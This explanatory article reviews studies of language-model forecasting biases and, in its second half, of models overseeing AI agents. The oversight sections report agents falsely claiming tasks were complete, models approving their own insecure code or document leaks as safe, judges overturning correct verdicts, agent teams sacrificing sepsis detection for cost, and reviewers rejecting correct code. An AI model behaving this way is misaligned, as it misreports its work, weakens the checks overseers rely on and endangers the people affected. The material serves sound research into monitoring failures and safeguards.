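Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the best model on ForecastBench scored 0.101 and superforecasters scored 0.081.

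Squaring the errors removes their direction. Suppose that half of 100 new businesses succeed and that nothing known in advance predicts which ones will. Three forecasters can then get the same score for different reasons.

| Forecaster | Forecast of success | Brier score | Average forecast minus success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 70% for every business | 0.29 | +20 points |
| Pessimist | 30% for every business | 0.29 | −20 points |
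| Overconfident forecaster | 70% for half of them, 30% for the rest | 0.29 | 0 |

Expected calibration error, a common measure of the gap between stated probabilities and observed frequencies, is 20 points for all three. Only the last column distinguishes the optimist from the pessimist, and calculating it requires knowing the outcomes.

### OptimismBench

People tend to overestimate the chance of good outcomes, especially in their own lives, and underestimate the chance of bad ones. Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, tried to measure this optimism bias in models without needing to know any outcomes. They wrote 60 scenarios about matters such as exams, product launches and exercise habits, with no stated odds. In separate calls, each model estimated the probability of success and the probability of failure. The score is

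skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

In one scenario, a student has attended most classes but finds some topics less familiar than others. GPT-5.4 gave a 72% chance of passing the exam and a 20% chance of not passing. The skew is 72 − (100 − 20) = −8, which Cho and Koshiyama count as pessimistic. GPT-5.4's average skew over all scenarios was +10.0, which they count as optimistic.

By this measure, 14 of the 16 models were optimistic, with scores from +4.2 for Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for GLM-4.7-flash. The other two, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (−5.1) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (−7.7), were pessimistic. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 scored +6.1. In a comparison of six languages, the model mattered much more than the language of the prompt.

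The labels "optimistic" and "pessimistic" are doubtful, because the formula treats success and failure identically. Rearranged, it is

skew = P(success) + P(failure) − 100

so a model that gave 20% to passing and 72% to failing would also score −8. Suppose the true chance of success is T, and a model has two separate faults. It shifts o points from failure to success out of optimism, and it adds a points to whichever outcome the question names. Then

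P(success) = T + o + a

P(failure) = (100 − T) − o + a

skew = 2a

A model that assigns 70% to success and 30% to failure scores zero, even if the true chances are equal, because its optimism raises one estimate as much as it lowers the other. Optimism would affect the score only if it changed one estimate more than the other.

Cho and Koshiyama's breakdown of six models, from a smaller set of runs, shows that this matters in practice.

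| Model | Average P(success) | Average P(failure) | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 57.3 | 55.8 | +13.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 54.2 | 55.5 | +9.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49.8 | 56.4 | +6.1 |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 53.8 | 51.2 | +5.0 |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 48.1 | 55.6 | +3.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.4 | 48.9 | −7.7 |

Three of the five "optimistic" models gave failure a higher average probability than success. Cho and Koshiyama attribute GPT-5.4-mini's score to inflating both estimates rather than to optimism, and the same description fits GPT-5.4. So the benchmark measures inconsistency, and its results most likely show that many models overestimate the probability of whatever outcome they are asked about. Huang found a similar tendency to affirm the question in moral dilemmas. Because the scenarios have no real outcomes, the benchmark can't show whether any model's forecasts are too hopeful.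 It also has no human answers for comparison.

The skew vanished when the scenario stated a base rate. When told that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model repeated the figure. This shows that models can report a number consistently, but not that a base rate would keep them consistent when they also had to weigh the details of a particular case.

Cho and Koshiyama also warned GPT-5.4 that AI systems are often too optimistic and told it to correct for this. They say the warning removed about a third of the skew, but they compare a drop of 3.6 points in the model's average estimate with a skew of 10.0, which is a different quantity. If the estimates for success and failure each fell by 3.6 points, the skew would fall by 7.2. The size of the effect is also uncertain because only one model received the warning.

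Post-training lowered the skew score in some model families and raised it in others. Cho and Koshiyama compared 11 pretrained models with their chatbot versions. The score fell by 5.6 to 16.2 points in all five Qwen pairs, but rose by 15.2 to 40.9 points in all four Llama pairs and by 53.5 in the one Gemma pair. In the two larger Llama pairs, about 40% of the pretrained model's answers were unusable, which makes those comparisons less reliable. The lower score was an improvement for Qwen3 14B, which went from +16.1 to almost exactly zero, but not for the smallest Qwen3, which moved further from zero, from −12.4 to −21.4.

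Asking both questions also makes it easy to remove the pull towards the named outcome. Averaging P(success) with 100 − P(failure) cancels this pull and leaves T + o. For the student's exam, the result is (72 + 80) / 2 = 76%. Any real optimism would remain, and detecting it still requires comparing forecasts with actual outcomes.

### Seeing too much persistence

A forecaster can also misjudge how long a change will last. Bini and colleagues tested this with a task from experimental economics, separate from their questionnaire on preferences and beliefs. The model saw 40 past values of a quantity that followed the rule

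xₜ = μ + ρ × xₜ₋₁ + random shock

and forecast the next two. It then saw the next value and forecast again. The number ρ, between 0 and 1, is the persistence of the series, meaning how much of today's value carries over to the next period. If μ is 0, ρ is 0.5 and the latest value is 10, the best forecasts are 5 and then 2.5. Someone who thought that ρ was 0.8 would forecast 8 and then 6.4, and so would expect an unusual value to fade too slowly.

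People make this mistake, and so did GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which Bini and colleagues class as their larger counterparts, estimated persistence roughly correctly. The task required reading charts, which only half of the twelve models in the study could do, so part of the difference may come from how well each model read them. All of these models are now old.

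Newer models also have trouble updating as evidence accumulates. Cho and Koshiyama gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6, sequences of evidence pointing in one direction, which should push the estimate steadily up or down. In English, the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28 to 33% of comparisons. The same models violated the conjunction rule in at most 10% of cases. A forecaster who follows a question for months has to update many times, so this weakness may matter more than conjunction errors.

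### Overconfidence

Overconfident forecasts are too extreme, like those of the third forecaster in the example of the new businesses. Developers often correct a bot's probabilities with a method called Platt scaling, which fits two numbers to its past forecasts and their outcomes:

corrected log odds = α × original log odds + β

An α below 1 pulls forecasts towards 50%, which corrects a bot's overconfidence. With α = 0.7 and β = 0, a forecast of 95% becomes 89%. If α is above 1, forecasts become more extreme, so with α = 1.3 and β still 0, the same forecast becomes 98%. The β term corrects a general lean towards "yes" or "no".

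*AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a synthesis of Metaculus's research, reports that this correction improved bots' Brier scores by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions. The gain shows that the bots were miscalibrated, but it is limited evidence of overconfidence because they could also have been underconfident or biased toward one answer.

Another finding is stronger evidence that bots' forecasts are too extreme. Among prize winners in the autumn 2025 tournament, bots that kept their forecasts between a set minimum and maximum tended to score higher (r = 0.48). The scoring rule partly explains this. Raising a forecast from 95% to 99% gains 100 × ln(0.99/0.95), or about 4 points, if the event happens, and loses 100 × ln(0.05/0.01), or about 161 points, if it doesn't. The higher forecast therefore raises the average score only if such events happen more than about 97.5% of the time.

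But the extreme forecasts that capping guards against often come from ordinary mistakes. Developers report that some bots misread open questions as already resolved and submitted near-certain forecasts. Such mistakes don't necessarily reflect overconfidence. Capping limits the damage from both misreading and overconfidence, so its success can't show which is more common. Developers who cap forecasts may also be more careful in other ways.

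### Hindsight and tests on past events

People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how predictable it was. Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this hindsight bias in 1975. One can measure it as

shift = probability reconstructed after learning the outcome − probability given beforehand

and a positive shift is the human pattern.

The evidence on models is mixed. Jhang cites a 2026 study by Matsuura and colleagues in which models comparing clinical timelines shifted their judgments in the same direction as humans do. Jhang's own experiment tended to show the opposite. It used 90 everyday situations, each with two possible outcomes. In one version, the model estimated the probability of an outcome in advance. In another, the model was told that the outcome had happened, then told to ignore this and predict from the situation alone.

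GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash at two levels of reasoning all gave lower probabilities on average after learning the outcome. Jhang had registered a test only for an increase, the direction seen in humans, so the decrease is an exploratory result. The models may have overcorrected for knowing the outcome. When Jhang removed only the instruction to ignore the outcome, the average estimate rose by 3.9 points for Sonnet and 0.9 points for Flash with high reasoning. The situations came from a public dataset, which may also have affected the answers.

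A model that resists hindsight when told to can still judge past decisions unfairly. GPT-4, for example, judged a medical treatment largely by whether the patient later died. People who use a model to review decisions may need to withhold the outcomes from it, rather than only tell it to disregard them.

Testing models on past events causes a separate problem, because their training data may include the outcomes. Suppose a model would earn a Brier score of 0.125 on events whose outcomes are not in its training data. If the data includes the outcomes of a fifth of the test questions, and the model gives those outcomes with certainty, its score improves to 0.8 × 0.125 = 0.100, although its ability to predict the future hasn't changed.

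Telling the model to forget the answers doesn't solve this. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, Li and colleagues found a 52% gap in Brier scores when models had to pretend not to know the answers (*Simulated Ignorance Fails*, 2026). Using events from after the model's training prevents it from remembering the answers, but a web search can still return articles published after the event. In its synthesis, Metaculus doubts several early claims of superhuman forecasting for such reasons. In one, a model narrowly beat the human crowd on 177 past questions, but an informal check on other questions didn't reproduce the result. FutureEval and ForecastBench avoid the problem by collecting forecasts before anyone knows the answers.

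### Prompts meant to improve forecasts

Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, tested whether better prompts improve forecasts. They gave GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 405B and two Claude 3.5 models 100 questions about events in December 2024, after the models' training had ended. They compared a plain request for a probability with 37 other prompts. The table shows how some of these prompts changed the Brier score, where negative numbers are improvements.

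| Instruction | Change in Brier score |
|---|---|
| Say how many of 100 similar cases would end this way | −0.014 |
| Start from the historical frequency of similar events | −0.011 |
| Reason step by step | −0.011 |
| Beware of overconfidence | 0.000 |
| Beware of anchoring | +0.001 |
| Avoid a bias towards round numbers | +0.011 |
| Use Bayesian reasoning | +0.030 |

In the main analysis, none of the 37 prompts reliably improved accuracy. The two that mention similar cases or events, and so direct the model to base rates, helped slightly in a simpler analysis. Telling the model to use Bayesian reasoning reliably made forecasts worse, as did telling it to propose several answers, evaluate them and select one. The models do well on textbook problems that supply a base rate and the strength of the evidence, but real questions supply neither, so a model told to use Bayes' rule has to invent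 the numbers.

The Bayesian prompt also made forecasts more extreme. They averaged 19.9 points from 50%, compared with 13.4 for the plain request. That alone doesn't explain the loss of accuracy, because step-by-step reasoning produced forecasts almost as far from 50% as the propose-and-select prompt did, and they were slightly more accurate than those from the plain request.

In a second study, Schoenegger and colleagues tested 18 longer prompts, some from earlier research, and added OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt reliably improved the forecasts. One prompt, written by superforecasters, asked for odds under several conditions and made forecasts less accurate, raising the Brier score by 0.023.

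These results come from models that had no access to news and were only a little better than always answering 50%, with average Brier scores between about 0.21 and 0.23. Instructions about how to use information might matter more for current bots, which have far more of it to work with, but the newer evidence is still discouraging. Metaculus optimised a prompt for GPT-4.1 by rewarding agreement with the crowd's forecasts. In a live tournament, the optimised prompt earned 2.76 points per question, compared with 4.71 for the original. Prompts with "Bayesian" in their title also did poorly in two small Metaculus experiments.

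Asking for base rates remains the most promising instruction to put in a prompt. In the autumn 2025 survey, 40% of the 15 best prize winners said their bots calculated base rates rigorously, compared with 7% of the lower half. This is only a correlation, and it concerns calculations built into the system more than instructions in the prompt.

Some instructions deliberately push a model's forecasts in one direction. In the standard prompt for its own bots, Metaculus tells them that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. That should help a model that overestimates change, but it could worsen the forecasts of one that already underestimates it. A warning against bias doesn't specify the size of the model's error, and sometimes doesn't specify the direction either, whereas Platt scaling estimates both from forecasts with known outcomes.

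## Language models as overseers of AI agents

A model overseeing an AI agent may review code before anyone merges it, rate the risk of sending an email, or decide whether an action should go ahead, stop or wait for a person. The overseer is often the same model as the agent, as when a coding assistant reviews a patch it has just written. Models tend to be lenient toward work that appears in the conversation as their own, and they also give too much weight to a verdict they were given in advance.

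### Which errors cost most

An overseer can stop a good action or let a bad one through. If p is the probability that an action is harmful, H is the cost of the harm and D is the cost of a needless stop, it should stop the action whenever

p × H > (1 − p) × D

If leaking a document is 100 times as bad as a needless delay, the overseer should stop any action with more than about a 1% chance of causing a leak. Being too lenient is therefore usually worse than being too strict, especially when nobody can undo the action.

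*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined agents that claimed to have finished a task when the system's records showed they hadn't. In one benchmark, these false claims made up 3% to 48% of failures, depending on the type of task. LLM judges were poor at catching them. For the same amount of human checking, a simple classifier based on word frequencies found four to eight times as many as the best judge.

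Model reviewers can also be too strict. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) found that models often rejected correct code when they had to explain their verdict and propose a fix.

### The human parallels

Psychologists have described several human biases that could also affect an overseer. People remember the options they chose more favourably than the ones they rejected (choice-supportive memory). They also stay committed to their own decisions, as Staw's participants did when they put more money into a failing division they had picked themselves.

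Confirmation bias affects how people test their ideas. In 1960 Peter Wason told 29 participants that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. The rule was any three increasing numbers, but only six participants got it right the first time they announced an answer. Those six had mostly tried triples that their own guess ruled out, while the others had mostly tried triples that fitted their guess.

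The fourth parallel is diffusion of responsibility. John Darley and Bibb Latané found in 1968 that people were less likely to help in an emergency when they believed others were present.

### When a model rates its own action

A model has self-attribution bias if it rates an action as safer or more correct when the conversation presents the action as the model's own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, tested ten models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for this bias. In the baseline condition, the model rated an action shown in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn condition, the action appeared as the model's own earlier message, and the user then asked the model to rate it. In the same-turn condition, the model produced the action and rated it in a single reply.

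One task was to fix real software bugs and rate the patches, and automated tests showed which patches worked. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated good patches from bad ones with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals

AUROC = P(good patch rated higher) + ½ × P(tie)

for a randomly chosen pair of one working and one failing patch. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in a new conversation, 0.92 in the previous-turn condition and 0.89 in the same-turn condition. So the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from about 1 in 100 to 8 and 11 in 100.

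Ratings rose most for the failing patches. If they had risen equally for every patch, the AUROC would not have changed, and a higher pass mark would have offset the increase.

In another task, planted comments had led models to write insecure code. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve this code when it was presented as the model's own work. Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak was its own action. The opposite pattern, with a high risk rating for the model's own action and a low one in a new conversation, was five to ten times rarer.

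Naming the author alone had little effect. When a patch appeared in a user's message, average risk ratings differed by at most about half a point, whether the prompt attributed the patch to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Letting Claude Sonnet 4 reason for longer did not consistently help, and Kraishan found much the same for other biases.

Khullar and colleagues also had ten models rate essays from another source as if the models had written them. Only three showed the bias, becoming more lenient on average. The other seven became harsher, Gemma 3 27B by 2.42 points. All the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the size of the effect in current models is unknown.

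### Why tests on fixed examples are misleading

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples that people or other models wrote. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's patches, its AUROC was 0.99 even when the conversation presented the patches as Claude's own. A developer who ran only this test would conclude that presenting patches this way was harmless.

The developer might then choose the wrong pass mark. Suppose failing patches in the test set almost never score above 6, so the developer approves anything rated 7 or higher. If the model gives its own failing patches two extra points, a patch it would have rated 5 in a new conversation gets a 7 and passes.

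GPT-5 wrote the patches in both cases and only the reviewer changed, so this comparison alone can't show that authorship matters. Claude might be a stricter reviewer than GPT-5. But Khullar and colleagues also tested many other pairings of author and reviewer, and the inflated ratings were concentrated where both were the same model.

### A human bias or an effect of the format

A model might favour its own work much as people do, or the chat format might discourage criticism, because a model normally continues from its earlier messages instead of looking for faults in them. The format can't be the whole explanation, because another model's patch in the same position usually wasn't favoured. A simple belief about authorship can't be the whole explanation either, because telling the model that it wrote the patch had little effect.

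*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) found something closer to the human bias. Gemma 3 12B chose between two possible latitudes for a city, received advice that supposedly came from another model, and could then change its answer. It changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. The difference disappeared when the prompt attributed the visible answer to another model. On very easy questions, Gemma usually abandoned a wrong answer that the experimenters had substituted for its own, so it wasn't just copying the answer it saw.

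In other experiments, the named author did affect models' answers. *Who Flips?* (2026) found that models changed their answers 7.1 percentage points more often when the prompt attributed a counterargument to their own earlier session. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) traced a similar effect on moral judgments to the word "your", and found it much weaker in newer models. These experiments tested arguments and opinions, and actions may need separate tests.

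*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) points to training as a cause. Models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when a user presented them, with an average "blind spot" rate of 64.5%. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error led some models to correct it. The failure looks more like a habit learned from text in which writers seldom correct themselves than an attempt to defend a decision.

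Self-attribution bias therefore runs in the same direction as the human biases, but its cause may be different. Choice-supportive memory distorts what people recall, whereas the model still has the whole action in its context. Models also don't always favour their own decisions. For example, having made the first investment did not lead o4-mini to put extra money into a failing division.

### Reviewers who know what to expect

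Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, tested four models as judges of agents' work. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files. Each judge assessed the same work with and without a note saying that an expert reviewer had already reached the opposite verdict to the judge's own. The note overturned up to 40% of correct verdicts, depending on the judge and the type of task.

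In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. The judge confirmed that all 200 were there with the right details, but then failed the agent because the expert had said it failed. In 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's harmful reversals and 75% of Claude Opus 4.7's, the judge investigated properly and reached the correct conclusion before overriding it. The two open models more often cut their investigation short or invented a reason to fail the work.

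Brown and colleagues call all of this confirmation bias, but overriding a correct conclusion is closer to the conformity that Asch studied. Deferring to a note can be reasonable, since an expert might know about a requirement that the judge missed. That defence is weaker when the writer admits to only skimming the work, but such a note still reversed about one in ten correct verdicts. On four of the five datasets, the notes were better at making judges fail good work than at making them pass bad work.

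The Claude judges reversed more correct verdicts in the runs where they investigated for longer. This doesn't show that the longer investigation caused the reversals, since a judge whose evidence contradicts the note has more to reconcile, so it may take more steps.

The best evidence on confirmation bias in Wason's sense comes from *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), which tested eleven models (counting versions with and without reasoning separately) on a number game like Wason's, with up to 45 turns. Every model mostly proposed triples that fitted its current guess. Reasoning raised Qwen3 32B's success rate from 33% to 41%, but lowered its ratio of tests that contradicted its guess to tests that fitted it from 0.50 to 0.14. The ratio was 1.79 among the people in Wason's study who were right first time.

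Testing a triple that fits a guess isn't always a mistake, because the result can still disprove the guess if the real rule is narrower. But the hidden rules in this game were mostly broad, and models that tried more triples contradicting their guesses tended to succeed more often.

Bias in how a model searches for evidence can have little effect on its verdict. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) used slanted prompts to steer how Llama 3.1 gathered evidence for fact-checking. About half of the documents it retrieved were unique to one version of the prompt, but the verdicts shifted by only 0 to 4%.

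### Teams in which nobody checks the whole

A team of agents can fail even if each member would have caught the problem alone. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running on the same Claude model. In one task, each had to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

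The agents were told to produce a program that caught at least 95% of sepsis cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the experiment measured which goal the agents gave up. With 28 septic patients among 100, a program would have to treat at least 27 of them at $4,000 each and discharge the other 73 patients at $500 each, for an average of $1,445.

Teams of agents gave up more safety than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the team's program caught 59 percentage points fewer of the cases than the single agent's did. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. So a model's record on one task is a poor guide to how a team of its copies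 will behave on another.

Srinivasan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 read the transcripts and record whether any agent tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. They then calculated how much of each arrangement's advantage over the ordinary team remained after adjusting for these three behaviours.

| Arrangement | Extra cases caught compared with the ordinary team (points) | Advantage left after allowing for the three behaviours (points) |
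|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The three behaviours account for 84% of the single agent's advantage. The safety lead was a coder whom the manager made responsible for the safety of the whole system, with authority to change any file. The safety document, which the manager wrote before dividing up the work, seems to have made the coders more cautious without making them test more. Only the combination of safety lead and safety document worked reliably across models; group chats and peer review did not, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems.

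The 84% may be too high, because Sonnet 4.6 knew how each program had performed before it read the transcripts. It had to support every finding with a quotation, but knowing the outcome could still have influenced what it looked for. On the recommendation task, the three behaviours explained the gap much less clearly.

The comparison with human bystanders only partly fits. Darley and Latané's participants knew about the emergency, while many coders never ran the complete program and so never saw the harm. The manager had also given each coder one module, and developers often want a model to stay within its assigned task. The setup is more like an organisation in which every department does its own job and nobody is responsible for the result.

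*Bystanders and the Murder of George Floyd* cites a meta-analysis which found that the human bystander effect doesn't hold in violent or dangerous emergencies, where the presence of others can even make people more likely to help. In footage of public violence from three countries, somebody intervened in nine out of ten incidents. When everyone can see the danger, people may no longer doubt that help is needed. The equivalent for a team of agents would be to show every member the results of testing the whole system, but Srinivasan and colleagues did not test this separately.

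Shehata and Li (2026), in *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, apply the term "bystander effect" to conformity. They told models what a group of other models had supposedly concluded, and GPT-5.4 often adopted the group's wrong answer while Claude Sonnet 4.6 never did. Appointing a safety lead wouldn't obviously help with this conformity.

### Safeguards

The simplest safeguard against self-attribution bias is to have the model review the action in a new conversation. Developers should also test the reviewer on actions the same model generated, in the format they plan to use.

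A model can still miss most of the errors when it reviews its work in a new conversation, though. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in code, documents and scripts that Claude Opus 4.6 had written, then had the model review the work. In a new conversation, it found only 27% of the errors. The score combined the share of errors found with the share of reported problems that were real. Reviewing in a new conversation scored 28.6%, compared with 27.1% for one review in the original conversation, a difference that could easily be chance. It did reliably beat a second review in the original conversation, which scored 21.7%. Because Song planted the errors, the experiment may understate how lenient a model is towards mistakes it made itself.

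Developers can hide earlier verdicts from a reviewer, just as they can hide earlier scores from a judge. If the reviewer has to see them, a warning helps. Brown and colleagues added one line telling Sonnet 4.6 that earlier reviews might be unreliable and that it should judge from the evidence. With the warning, the earlier reviews overturned 5% of correct verdicts, down from 18%, but they also corrected only 12% of wrong verdicts, down from 30%.

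Whether that is worthwhile depends on how accurate the judge is. If it is right 80% of the time without a note, its accuracy with a contradictory note is

0.80 × 0.82 + 0.20 × 0.30 = 71.6% without the warning

0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.12 = 78.4% with it

On these figures, the warning helps any judge that is right more than about 58% of the time. But every note in the experiment contradicted the judge, so the note was wrong whenever the judge was right. If real notes come from a careful reviewer, ignoring them could do more harm. It may be safer to phrase a suspicion as a question, since asking Sonnet 4.6 to check for a type of error swayed it much less than telling it the error was there.

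Reviewers can also learn to look for evidence against their first impression. Jhaveri and colleagues tried two prompts that encouraged models to consider opposites. The prompts raised the average success rate of the six reasoning models from 42% to 56%. For the five models without reasoning, one prompt raised the average from 19% to 25% and the other lowered it to 13%.

None of these measures helps if the agent and the overseer have learned the same mistake. Using a different model as the overseer may not solve this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that on one dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports the same trend.

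Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why switching to another model family may achieve little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁ × p₂ + ρ × √[p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂)]

In the main analysis of 15 open models, choosing the second model from another family lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. The table shows the formula's results at those two correlations for an agent that accepts 20% of false claims.

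| Overseer | False claims it accepts | Correlation | False claims both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same family | 20% | 0.36 | 9.8% |
| Different family, equally accurate | 20% | 0.26 | 8.2% |
| Different family, less accurate | 25% | 0.26 | 9.5% |
| Same family, more accurate | 10% | 0.36 | 6.3% |

In this example, a more accurate overseer from the same family is better than an equally accurate one from another family. Mixing families also had only a small measured benefit, and in one version of the analysis mixed pairs did slightly worse. Gorbett and colleagues had both models judge the same fixed claims, and note that errors may be more correlated when one model judges another's work.

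Checks that don't rely on a model's judgment can catch some of these shared errors. For example, a developer can run the code's tests or query a database to see whether the records are there. Since the Claude judges sometimes found the right evidence and then overruled it, a developer could also have a failed test block an action automatically instead of letting the overseer decide how much the failure matters.
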